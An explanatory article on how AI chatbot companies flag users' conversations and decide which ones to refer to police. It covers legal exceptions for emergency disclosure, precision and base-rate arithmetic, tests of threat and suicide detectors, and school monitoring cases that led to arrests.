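# When AI companies report users to the police: deciding which flagged conversations to refer, and how fast

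## How a flagged chat reaches the police

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), monitor what people type into them. Software scans the conversations for signs of violence, suicide and other dangers and flags the worrying ones. People then triage the flagged conversations, sorting them by how serious and urgent they look. In a small share of cases, the company makes a referral, giving the police information about a user without a court order.

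*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. A referral can stop a shooting, but it can also send armed officers to the home of someone who was drafting a crime novel. A flagged chat goes through an automated scan, a first human review, a deeper investigation and a decision on whether to refer it. If the company refers the chat, it must then choose who receives the referral and what to hand over. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of this sequence for ChatGPT.

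### From the scan to the decision

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots, too many for staff to read every chat, so software screens the chats first. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists tools that include classifiers (models that score how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as threats), reasoning models (language models that work through a chat before judging it), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Hash-matching does little against threats, since a newly typed threat has no fingerprint on record. Mostly classifiers and reasoning models must therefore distinguish a real plan for violence from a thriller, a song lyric, a history essay or a bad joke.

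The scan takes seconds, but detection can take longer because, as OpenAI acknowledges, each message may look harmless alone and a pattern may show only over a long conversation or several of them. The software can also entirely miss someone planning harm, for example if they write guardedly or in a language the developers trained it poorly on. A few cases come from reports by users or outsiders instead.

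A human reviewer then reads the flagged passage with the conversation around it and dismisses the case, bans the user or passes the case up. Reading takes minutes, but the wait in the queue can be far longer. If reviewers work through flags in order of arrival, an attack planned for tonight may wait behind several thousand harmless flags, such as song lyrics, so the scan needs to rank cases by urgency. Reviewers sometimes take harmless remarks seriously and sometimes dismiss real threats. They lack the tone of voice and shared history that would tell a friend whether a remark was serious, and because nearly everything they see turns out to be harmless, they may come to expect that. If the company bans a user, it no longer sees what the person writes next, and the person can move to another chatbot.

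Investigators then review the remaining cases. They read the user's earlier chats, look for linked accounts and try to judge whether the threat is credible (the evidence suggests that the person means it and could carry it out) and imminent (the harm may come too soon to wait for ordinary legal process). This is usually the slow part, because they have to work out what a person is like from their account. Unlike the police, they cannot interview the user's teacher or find out whether there is a gun in the house, so a company that waits for certainty is waiting for evidence that only the police could collect. OpenAI has made some allowance for this with criteria that let it refer a user who never discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

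Finally, someone with authority has to approve the referral. Ordinary organisational problems can delay this step. The approver may be asleep, the lawyers may want another look, or the investigator and the manager may unknowingly use different thresholds. A written threshold and a rota that covers nights and weekends remove much of this delay with little loss of accuracy.

### Whom to tell, and what to tell them

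Local police can reach a user fastest, but the company often does not know where the user is. A paying customer has given a name and billing details, but a free account may come with little more than an email address and an IP address, which gives a rough location at best and a false one if the user hides it. National police are better equipped to trace people, but involving them adds a hand-off before an officer sets out. If the user lives abroad, the company must also work out which force is responsible and which language to use.

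Police are a poor fit for some cases. A crisis service has staff who know how to talk to a suicidal person, and in August 2025 OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* stated that the company was not sending self-harm cases to the police. When the user is a teenager, a parent may be the right recipient. Constantin reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teen's account over violence. But the teenager may be afraid of the parent, or the parent may not believe the alert. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for outside developers, recommends contacting emergency services such as local police when a child is in imminent danger.

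Whoever receives the report also has to believe it. "Swatters" phone in false emergencies to send armed police to a victim's home, so a dispatcher has good reason to doubt a stranger who claims to work for an AI company and says a user is about to kill someone. If the company hasn't agreed on a contact in advance, its staff can lose an hour proving who they are.

The report needs to include the messages that caused alarm, the reasons for thinking the danger is real, and whatever the company knows about the user's identity and location. Officers can't act if the company sends too little, but sending the whole account may expose years of private medical, sexual and legal conversations that the police don't need. Excerpts can also mislead officers, who may mistake a role-play for a confession if the opening line that set it up is left out.

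Officers often want more than the first report contains. OpenAI's policy on government requests for user data (OpenAI, 2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives US police the content of chats on request, except in emergencies. Police who invoke the exception must describe the emergency, explain why they have no time to obtain legal process, and show how the data would help avert the harm. OpenAI normally notifies a user before disclosing data in response to a government demand, but may withhold notice where it could create danger.

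Emergency requests go from police to AI companies, the opposite direction from referrals, so the two counts should not be added together. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and, according to its *Trust & transparency*, 28 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported none for the second half of 2025.

### The US emergency exception

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars the providers it covers from voluntarily disclosing the contents of users' communications to others, including the police. One of several exceptions, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), allows emergency disclosures. It lets a provider give a government body the relevant communications if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that disclosure cannot wait.

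"Good faith" concerns what the company honestly believed when it acted, so an honest referral does not become unlawful because the user turns out to have been writing fiction. The test would not protect a company that used an emergency as a pretext, for instance to help police who lacked grounds for a warrant. A short written record of what the investigators saw, what they concluded and when is therefore valuable. The exception also requires urgency. It is poorly suited to a user who seems likely to become violent some day, with no sign of when, or to a case that the company thought urgent and then left for a week.

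The exception permits disclosure but does not require it. A provider that believes an attack is coming and stays silent does not breach this provision, though other laws, such as Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, do impose duties to report. The exception also leaves providers room to decline police requests. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the 10 emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025. Its report does not explain the other nine, which may include requests that named no identifiable account.

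The Act may not cover chatbot companies, though their policies suggest it does. According to a Lawfare article, it applies to two kinds of provider: electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Congress had email and rented computer time in mind. A person typing to a chatbot is writing to the company's own machine, which may not count as communicating with anybody.

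In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Act covers conversations with AI models. For more than 20 years, US courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is on the other end, and search queries as the contents of those communications. Prompts and replies look much the same. She adds that a federal agent applied for a warrant under the Act to get a ChatGPT user's data, though she acknowledges that the agent may have pasted in a standard paragraph. Panelists in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* thought many chatbots probably fall into both categories, and *From Prompt to Production* concludes that the Act probably prevents parties to civil lawsuits from subpoenaing chats from the provider.

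The main threat to this view is a 2024 ruling by a California court of appeal that Meta and Snap fall outside the Act because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. Many AI companies train models on their users' chats, so the same reasoning could apply to them. The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the ruling, and the appellate law firm GMSR's page on the case, *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, still showed no decision in July 2026.

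Whether the Act covers an AI company hardly matters in a real emergency. A covered company can refer the chat under the emergency exception, and a company outside the Act isn't subject to its prohibition, though it is still bound by its own promises and any other privacy law that applies. Coverage matters when a chat is troubling but not yet urgent, because a covered company would then need a different exception, such as the user's consent. Other rules apply outside the United States. OpenAI, for example, serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company under Irish law.

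### Why most flags are false

Three measures describe how well a detector or reviewer performs. Recall is the share of real dangers it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the danger is real. Unlike the first two, precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all users in whom the danger is real. When the base rate is tiny, even an excellent detector can have very low precision.

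An example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a chatbot has 1 billion weekly users and that 1,000 of them are planning an attack. The first number is realistic, since Pfefferkorn puts OpenAI's weekly users at more than a tenth of the world's population. The second number and all the rates that follow are made up. A detector scans everyone and flags 90% of the people planning attacks and 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers keep 80% of the real cases that reach them and 1% of the harmless ones. Investigators then keep 90% of the remaining real cases and 2% of the remaining harmless ones.

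| Stage | Planners remaining | Harmless users remaining | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the scan | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the detector | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| After first review | 720 | about 10,000 | 7% |
| After investigation | 648 | about 200 | 76% |

The detector wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless users, yet more than 99.9% of its flags are false. After human review and investigation, about three in four of the remaining flags are correct. Of the 1,000 planners, the detector missed 100, reviewers dismissed 180 and investigators dismissed 72. Later stages cannot recover anyone an earlier stage let go, so these 352 are never referred to the police.

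At five minutes a flag, reviewing a million flags a week would take about 2,100 full-time reviewers. In August 2025 OpenAI described its reviewers as a "small team". A company with 50 reviewers working at that speed could handle 24,000 flags a week, about a fortieth of the total, and would have to set its detector to flag far fewer people. It would then miss more planners, who would not appear in its review queue or its statistics.

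The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats errors at each stage as independent, so that the reviewers' 1% and the investigators' 2% hold for whatever the previous stage passes on. In practice, the harmless chats that a detector wrongly flags are the ones that most resemble plans, such as realistic fiction and furious venting, and people misjudge them for the same reasons. If investigators kept 10% of the harmless cases instead of 2%, about 1,000 would get through and precision would fall from 76% to 39%. Investigators gain much more from information the earlier stages lacked, such as older chats or a second account, than from rereading the same text.

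The base rate matters as much as any of these rates, but nobody knows it. If there were 100 planners among the billion and everything else stayed the same, about 65 real cases would reach the police alongside the same 200 false ones, so precision would be 24%.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in Q3 2026, or roughly 15 a week, far fewer than the 848 in the invented example. People planning attacks may be much rarer than one in a million, OpenAI's threshold may be much stricter, or the company may miss most planners. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline. The number of referrals alone can't establish precision, which depends on what the police found, or recall, which also depends on how many attackers the company never referred.

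### When a referral is worth making

Suppose that investigators put the probability of real danger in a particular case at p. Let B be the benefit of referring someone who is dangerous, and C the cost of referring someone who is not, each measured against staying silent. The expected gain from a referral is pB, the expected loss is (1 − p)C, and a referral is worth making when the first is larger:

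pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C).

C is the harm a referral can do, including the fright and danger of a police visit, the exposure of private writing, the officers' wasted time and some loss of trust among everyone else. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer users, Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were "incensed". B is the harm a referral would avert, multiplied by the chance that the police can find the person and do something useful.

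The threshold for referring a case depends on how much good a right referral does compared with the harm a wrong one does. If the good is 99 times the harm, the threshold is a probability of 1/(99 + 1), or 1%. If it is four times the harm, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. In the invented example, referring a case that has passed only the first review would be right about 7% of the time on average, so the company should refer it immediately at a ratio of 99 but investigate first at a ratio of four. People who disagree about a referral may agree on how dangerous the user is and differ only on how much harm a mistaken police visit does.

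C rises as referrals multiply, which complicates the low threshold. A police force that receives 10,000 false alarms a week will stop reading them, so each wrong referral does more harm and the right ones do no good. A company that refers at 7% must also meet the good-faith test. It can argue that a 7% chance of a shooting is itself a danger of death, which seems a fair use of "danger", but 93% of the people referred at that probability would be harmless.

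Delay lowers B. A referral that arrives after the attack can't prevent it, and each day of waiting leaves the police less time to act. Suppose that B starts at 99 times C and halves every day. The threshold then rises from 1% to about 2% after one day, 7.5% after three and 56% after seven. Evidence that justified a referral on Monday may no longer justify one the following Monday, because the referral has become less useful while a mistaken one would do as much harm as before.

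This gives a rough answer to how long an investigation may take. Consider the 10,720 cases left after first review, and hold C fixed. If the ratio of B to C is 99, referring all of them at once yields 720 × 99 − 10,000, a net gain of 61,280 in units of C. Investigating first and referring only the 848 survivors yields 648 × 99 − 200, or 63,952, if the investigation takes no time. If B halves daily, that small advantage disappears after about an hour and a half. At a ratio of four, referring everyone produces a net loss of 7,120, while investigating first produces a gain of 2,392 and remains worthwhile for nearly four days. The daily halving is an assumption about one kind of threat. B may vanish within hours if a user says they will act tonight, but it barely falls in a week if a user talks vaguely of next year, so the company has more time to investigate.

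## Tests of automated detectors of threats and suicide risk

The detector in the invented example caught 90% of the people planning attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. Outsiders do not know the real figures for ChatGPT or Claude. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that AI companies largely do not disclose the criteria, volumes and error rates of their police referrals. Researchers have published tests of other detectors, mostly for suicide risk. Tests on violent threats are scarce. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) found only a few earlier studies, and the ones it describes deal mainly with Urdu.

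### Four tests and their results

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in all. A language model scored each message, given the three before it, from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each of 28 written descriptions, such as a user expressing intent to hurt others. Two of the researchers then read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

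In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Ash's chat model is trained to give out crisis contacts, and a separate classifier shows a banner with the same contacts when it detects risk. Another language model, the "judge", read every conversation four times. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged and the classifier had missed. They also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the software's results.

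Supportiv runs anonymous group chats in which a classifier alerts a human moderator if someone seems suicidal. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), by current and former Supportiv employees Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, compared the classifier's alerts with the moderators' judgements, using transcripts from 2024.

In *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), four mental-health professionals labelled 600 public Reddit posts with any of seven kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence, or with none. Fifteen language models then labelled the same posts.

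| Test | Source of the correct answers | Recall | Precision | Main error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore and colleagues, suicidal thoughts | Two researchers reading every flag | Unknown | 85% (69 of 81) | Role-play taken as real |
| Moore and colleagues, violent thoughts | Two researchers reading every flag | Unknown | 62% (82 of 133) | Role-play taken as real |
| Stamatis and colleagues, the judge | Clinicians reading 600 random chats | 100% (6 of 6) | 55% (6 of 11) | False alarms |
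| Shukla and colleagues | Moderators on duty | 88% | 46% | False alarms |
| Byun and colleagues, GPT-5 | Four clinicians | 87% | About 83% | Slightly more wrong labels than missed ones |

The 62% is the only figure here for violence, and it would be lower in ordinary traffic because real cases were far more common among these 19 users than among chatbot users in general. All 19 had shown signs of delusional thinking, and at least one wrote about killing an AI company's employees. A flag counted as correct if the message fitted the written description, which covers a parent who plans to spank a child, so many correct flags would be of no interest to the police.

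Supportiv's classifier agreed with the moderators 90.3% of the time, even though its precision was only 46%, because most of what it read was harmless and every harmless case it left unflagged counted as agreement. Its recall, precision and false-positive rate of 9.5% together imply that about one case in twelve was real. A classifier that never flagged anything would therefore have agreed with the moderators about 92% of the time. A company that reports only its detector's accuracy tells the public very little about how well the detector works.

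The Ash audit shows how staffing can determine a detector's threshold. In September 2025, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings and the classifier had missed. Of these 276 conversations, 45 were real cases. The clinicians couldn't sustain this workload, so in December they required at least three flags out of four, which gave them 68 conversations, 35 of them real cases. Precision among the reviewed conversations rose from 16% to 51%. The stricter rule appears to have done little harm. Among the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags, the clinicians found no user at risk who had gone without crisis contacts, though this doesn't show that none of those users were suicidal.

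The audit also gives some reason to run two different systems. The classifier missed 80 conversations that clinicians confirmed, but in 77 of them the chat model had already given the user crisis contacts.

### OpenAI's estimate of how many users are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Shukla and colleagues cite roughly 1.2 million people a week who discuss suicidal thoughts on ChatGPT. OpenAI's post gives no equivalent figure for violence.

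OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, because small differences in how it measures something so rare can greatly affect the result. If its detector wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand and nobody corrected for it, those errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. The company did not publish the detector's recall or precision, though it acknowledges that useful recall requires accepting some false positives.

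By contrast, 69% of the posts in *CRADLE Bench* described a crisis. Researchers have to collect cases from a source that contains enough of them, but a detector's precision on such a source does not carry over to ChatGPT. Its recall carries over better, but only if people write to a chatbot roughly as they write on a Reddit support forum.

### When the experts disagree

OpenAI also asked clinicians to rate ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians were judging whether a reply was desirable, so this figure does not show how often they would agree that a user is in danger. The disagreement still raises a problem for anyone testing a detector, because unreliable labels limit how well the detector can score.

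If two clinicians each give the right answer 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 75% of cases (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). A detector that was always right would agree with each of them only 85% of the time. One that agreed with a single clinician 95% of the time would probably have learned that clinician's mistakes.

People disagree more about flagged messages, the only kind a company's reviewers see. In the study by Moore and colleagues, three members of the research team labelled each message, using definitions the team had written. They were unanimous on 88% of the messages drawn at random, most of which were plainly innocuous, but on only 60% of those the language model had flagged.

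Researchers can reduce errors in human labels by having a senior expert settle disputes, though this can introduce bias. Byun and colleagues sent 131 of their 600 posts back to a psychologist because the original labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude. This review corrects some human errors, but it misses posts that the clinicians and the models got wrong in the same way, so those models' scores may be slightly too high.

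Simulation avoids the disagreement because researchers set the risk level in advance. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used language models to play ten characters, each with an assigned suicide risk of none, low, high or immediate, in 90 conversations with chatbots. Real people at immediate risk may not write like these characters.

### From predicting deaths to reading messages

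Older clinical research scored its predictions against an objective outcome, whether the patient died. In 2019 Belsher and others reviewed statistical models for predicting suicide and found that most had a precision of about 1% or less for deaths. Suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients, which kept precision low, as in the invented example.

Software has since become much better at recognising suicidal thoughts in writing, even when they are expressed indirectly. *K-Bench* (2026), which uses synthetic conversations and scoring calibrated by clinicians, found that the leading models assessed several forms of risk very consistently, while weaker ones often failed to explore the risk. Response is also faster, with Supportiv's moderators following up an average of 71 seconds after an alert.

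There is much less evidence of progress at prediction. None of the four tests scored a detector against what users later did, so their precision of 46% to 85% can't be compared with the earlier 1%. The tests measured how well detectors recognized expressions of suicidal thoughts, and most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide. Judging risk from a person's general account of themselves is even harder. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, which used what patients wrote about how they saw themselves, suicide risk was harder to detect than depression. The best language model reached an AUROC of 0.731 for suicide risk, meaning it would score a random at-risk patient above a random patient not at risk about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

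### Where detectors go wrong

Moore and colleagues had persistent trouble getting the model to separate fiction and role-play from sincere statements, and they rewrote its instructions many times. Showing the model only three earlier messages probably made this harder. One of the 19 users began by discussing science fiction with the chatbot and came to believe they were a character with supernatural powers. A rule that ignores anything framed as a story would have missed this change.

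Joking can make a harmless message look dangerous or a serious one look harmless. A crude joke about killing a boss can use the same words as a threat. Shukla and colleagues point out that people in real distress also joke, because saying it directly is uncomfortable. Some attackers use humour to mislead. The manifesto of the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 was full of irony and in-jokes that he meant outsiders to take literally.

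*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested detectors of grievance, a sense of having been wronged that threat assessors treat as one warning sign of violence. Quotation was one of the main problems. A widely used dictionary of grievance terms counts "we condemn these threats" much like a threat, and one Italian sentence condemning violence set off six of its 22 categories. A model did better when it read the whole post instead of one sentence, and its average precision (precision averaged over different levels of recall) on quoted or reported speech rose from 0.21 to 0.34, which is still poor. This is an everyday case for a chatbot company, since someone who has received a death threat may well paste it in and ask what to do.

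Systems that look for familiar phrases miss slang and private codes. One Ash user devised a code with symbols for self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but the chat model, which had the explanation in the conversation, understood and gave crisis contacts. Detectors can also mistake general distress for suicide risk. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* reports that GPT-4o mini could not reliably tell depression or anxiety from suicidal language until the researchers gave it labelled examples.

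Recall can drop sharply in languages that the developers covered less well. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested older models on abusive comments, which are easier to find than plans for violence. GPT-4.1 had 94% precision and 58% recall. A company that checked only the flagged comments would think the detector excellent, although it missed 42% of the abusive ones. Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo more context raised its recall to 79%, but it then flagged more than one in five harmless comments.

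Some danger is visible only across many conversations, and the tests barely cover it. The simulated conversations in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* stopped at 20 turns, but the longest real conversation in the logs of Moore and colleagues ran to 5,067 messages, and one user had 984 separate conversations. Checking every message also makes false flags more likely. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and each error is independent, a harmless user who sends a thousand messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. The company therefore has to judge the pattern and shouldn't give much weight to a single alarming message in a very long history.

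Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, propose monitoring the chatbot's side of the conversation instead. They trained detectors on 47,062 synthetic AI responses to spot eight behaviours that could contribute to psychological harm, and aim to add up the signals over time. On a set of conversations about delusions, the detections clustered within particular conversations. Such detectors could point reviewers to chats that are going badly, but they would do little to find a user who plans an attack and gets only sensible replies.

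Finally, users may reveal no target, means or date. Tian and Rizoiu note that most lone attackers write or record their grievances beforehand, but usually obliquely, without an explicit threat. A detector that requires a target, means or date will miss such attackers, while one that flags grievance will also flag many other people. In their random sample of sentences from public Facebook posts, 12.9% contained grievance or a related sign. Tian and Rizoiu warn that neither a dictionary match nor a model's score is evidence of intent or future violence.

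### Why text rarely shows that harm is imminent

A person who will act tonight can write the same sentence as someone who has felt the same way for years. The clinicians who labelled *CRADLE Bench* marked 43% of the crises as past. Even their most serious suicide category, "active", means that the person has described an intent, method or preparation, and doesn't firmly establish when they might act. If the user stops writing, the company can't infer anything from that.

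When Supportiv's classifier raises an alert, a human moderator in the conversation asks the user whether they want to kill themselves right now. The moderator immediately refers anyone who says yes, or can't confirm that they are safe, to a list of live crisis services. Moderators referred 5,472 users this way in 2024. A chatbot could ask the same question, though the weaker models in *K-Bench* often failed to. Asking is better suited to suicide risk than to violence, because someone planning an attack has good reason to lie.

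Requiring every threat to be imminent is therefore a poor rule. The text seldom reveals when a user plans to act, but it sometimes reveals preparation. Cheon and colleagues would normally expect a threat to be imminent before a company refers it, but they argue that insisting on this would exclude a user who has plainly obtained a weapon and has not set a date. They would allow referral in that case if the preparations are concrete and a human reviewer has confirmed both the intent and a realistic possibility of carrying it out.

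### Why flagged cases cannot show what a detector misses

Checking only the text a detector flagged leaves its recall unknown, because nobody reads the rest. Tian and Rizoiu found a published evaluation that shows what such a check can miss. Researchers had tested the grievance dictionary on 2,000 sentences, half chosen for their high scores and half supposedly at random, but the "random" sentences all had scores near zero. Human raters still found signs of grievance or related categories in 228 of those 1,000, which a test of only the high-scoring sentences would have missed.

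The same problem affects the apparently perfect recall Moore and colleagues found for violent thoughts in a smaller check of ten messages the model had flagged and ten drawn at random. The model caught all eight real cases, but all eight were among the ten it had flagged. Violent messages were so rare that ten random messages were very unlikely to include any, so the model had almost no opportunity to miss one. The pooled results for all 28 descriptions give a fairer picture, with recall of 99% on messages drawn from the model's own flags and 76% on those drawn at random.

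The remedy is to have people read a random sample of all conversations, as the Ash clinicians did. Their 600 conversations contained only six real cases, so the judge's true recall could be as low as 54%, even though it caught all six. A large company could measure recall for suicide risk much more precisely. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs, a random sample of 10,000 users would contain about 15 of them. A detector that caught all 15 could still be missing nearly one in five such users, but a larger sample would reduce that uncertainty.

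Random sampling is impractical for planned attacks. If, hypothetically, one user in a million were planning an attack, reviewers would have to read the chats of 10 million people to find ten planners. A company can instead sample cases just below its threshold, or run a second detector of a different kind and review the cases that only one of them flagged. Neither method finds the cases that both detectors score as harmless. Those come to light when a friend reports the user, or when the police identify an attacker and someone looks up the account.

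## School monitoring software and school threat assessment

AI companies publish little about what happened to the users they referred to the police. Better figures are available for American schools because reporters and students can get them through public-records laws. Lurye (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, that thousands of school districts run software that scans what children write on school accounts and alerts adults to signs of suicide or violence.

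### From a pupil's screen to a phone call

About 1,500 districts use the monitoring software Gaggle, according to Newsday. Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes how the company reviews emails, documents, chats and web activity on school accounts and devices. Software flags an item, and an employee reads it with the surrounding text and discards it if it looks harmless. A second reviewer rates the severity and urgency of the rest. Staff email the school about items that are worrying but not urgent, and phone if someone seems to be in immediate danger. If three attempts to reach the school's contacts fail and a child's life appears to be at risk, Gaggle asks the police for a welfare check.

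Gaggle has said it responds to the most serious incidents in around 15 minutes. It can be this quick partly because each school has named the people to call, so Gaggle does not have to work out where a child lives or convince a sceptical dispatcher, as an AI company might.

Gaggle sells an optional service that notifies local authorities of imminent threats arising after the school day, so a police officer may respond at night to a message that a counsellor would handle during school hours. Some school staff prefer to take the calls themselves. In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) quoted a Denver schools official who was grateful for a call at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

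Giving staff fast access to alerts also takes away some of students' privacy. Gaggle stores a screenshot of the content that triggered each alert, and anyone who had the link to a screenshot could once open it. Newsday reports that school officials in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave journalists access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents through these links, some of them about suicide attempts. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so that staff who get an alert on their phones late at night can read it quickly.

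Not every vendor has people checking the flags. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten advertised automated flagging by AI, but only six mentioned a human review team. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock, and two offered crisis response by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion. Where the vendor has no reviewers, a school employee is the first person to read the flagged text. Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* (2024) describes a counsellor who got a call because a young child had searched for "how to die". The child was curious and in no distress. The counsellor still values the program because other alerts have let her help pupils who needed it.

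Human review may also be very quick. *Beyond the Classroom*, an article in a Northwestern University law journal, reports criticism that Gaggle expects low-paid contract reviewers to process hundreds of incidents an hour. Even at 200 an hour, a reviewer would have 18 seconds for each incident, compared with the five minutes allowed in the invented example.

Gaggle says that about 0.0036% of the items it scans become incidents that an adult should know about, and that it calls the police in about 0.41% of those. If both rates apply to the 10 billion items it says it analysed in one school year, it raised about 360,000 incidents and called the police about 1,500 times. The second figure counts only the calls Gaggle makes itself. Districts choose their own emergency contacts, who may be police officers or may pass alerts to them. A vendor's claim that it hardly ever contacts the police can therefore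 be true even if its alerts regularly lead to arrests.

### What two districts' records show

Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to an analysis of the district's records described in Lurye's report. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

Gaggle says its staff check flagged items before alerting a school, so this is roughly one-third precision after human review. The standard was also loose, since an alert counted as correct if it raised any real concern, and most real concerns fall far short of an imminent attack. Gaggle's reviewers see content without the pupil's name or background, so they may not know, as the pupil's English teacher would, that a grim story was an assignment.

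Gaggle wrongly flagged photography pupils' work as containing nudity, and staff called the pupils to the principal's office. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so only pupils with backups could show that it was wrong. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce such errors. School officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if there were 100 such threats, all within the same ten months, they would make up about 8% of the alerts.

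Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. The district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change. Student journalists waited months for records they requested about the switch. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees over that delay. The jury trial on the monitoring is due in January 2027.

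In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the schools' safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Lurye reports that they led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who may be dangerous to themselves or others. That is about one case for every seven alerts, though the figures don't show whether the other alerts were false or whether all 72 children needed to go to hospital. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

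### Arrests that began with an alert

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school email account. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican", though she is not. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". The monitoring software Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

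The sentence the software flagged did resemble a threat, but reading the rest of the chat for a few minutes would have explained it. Tennessee, however, had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little time for that reading. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school system had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

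In 2025, a 13-year-old at Southwestern Middle School in DeLand, Florida, typed "how to kill my friend" into ChatGPT on a school device during class. NDTV's *How To Kill My Friend* reports that the monitoring software Gaggle detected the message on the device, and that a campus police officer received the alert and detained him. OpenAI had no part in the reported events. The boy said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. Police took him to the local jail, Euronews (2025) reported.

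In September 2025, deputies in the same county detained a 15-year-old who had typed on his school laptop that he would bring a gun to school and shoot another pupil. According to a local television report in the AI Incident Database, a Gaggle alert reached the deputy stationed at the school, who caught the boy before he boarded the bus home. The boy admitted writing the threat but said he was angry about being picked on and had not meant it. This case is harder than the Tennessee one because no surrounding joke explained the message, and waiting until morning would have been a real risk.

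Some of these systems capture text that nobody was meant to receive. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a boy in Marana, Arizona, who was drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school unless he got a better grade, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The principal phoned her within an hour. She explained that it was a joke, and the boy had a clean disciplinary record, but the school suspended him. The family's lawsuit is before an Arizona court. People also type many things into chatbots without expecting a human to read them.

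The closest parallel to a referral by an AI company is a case in which Snapchat alerted the FBI without going through a school. Its software had detected a Florida girl's joke about school shootings in a private story. Police arrested her at school within hours, according to her lawyer. In all these cases the adults acted fast enough to stop a real attack. Where they went wrong, they had spent almost no time finding out what the child meant.

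### Whether the alerts save lives

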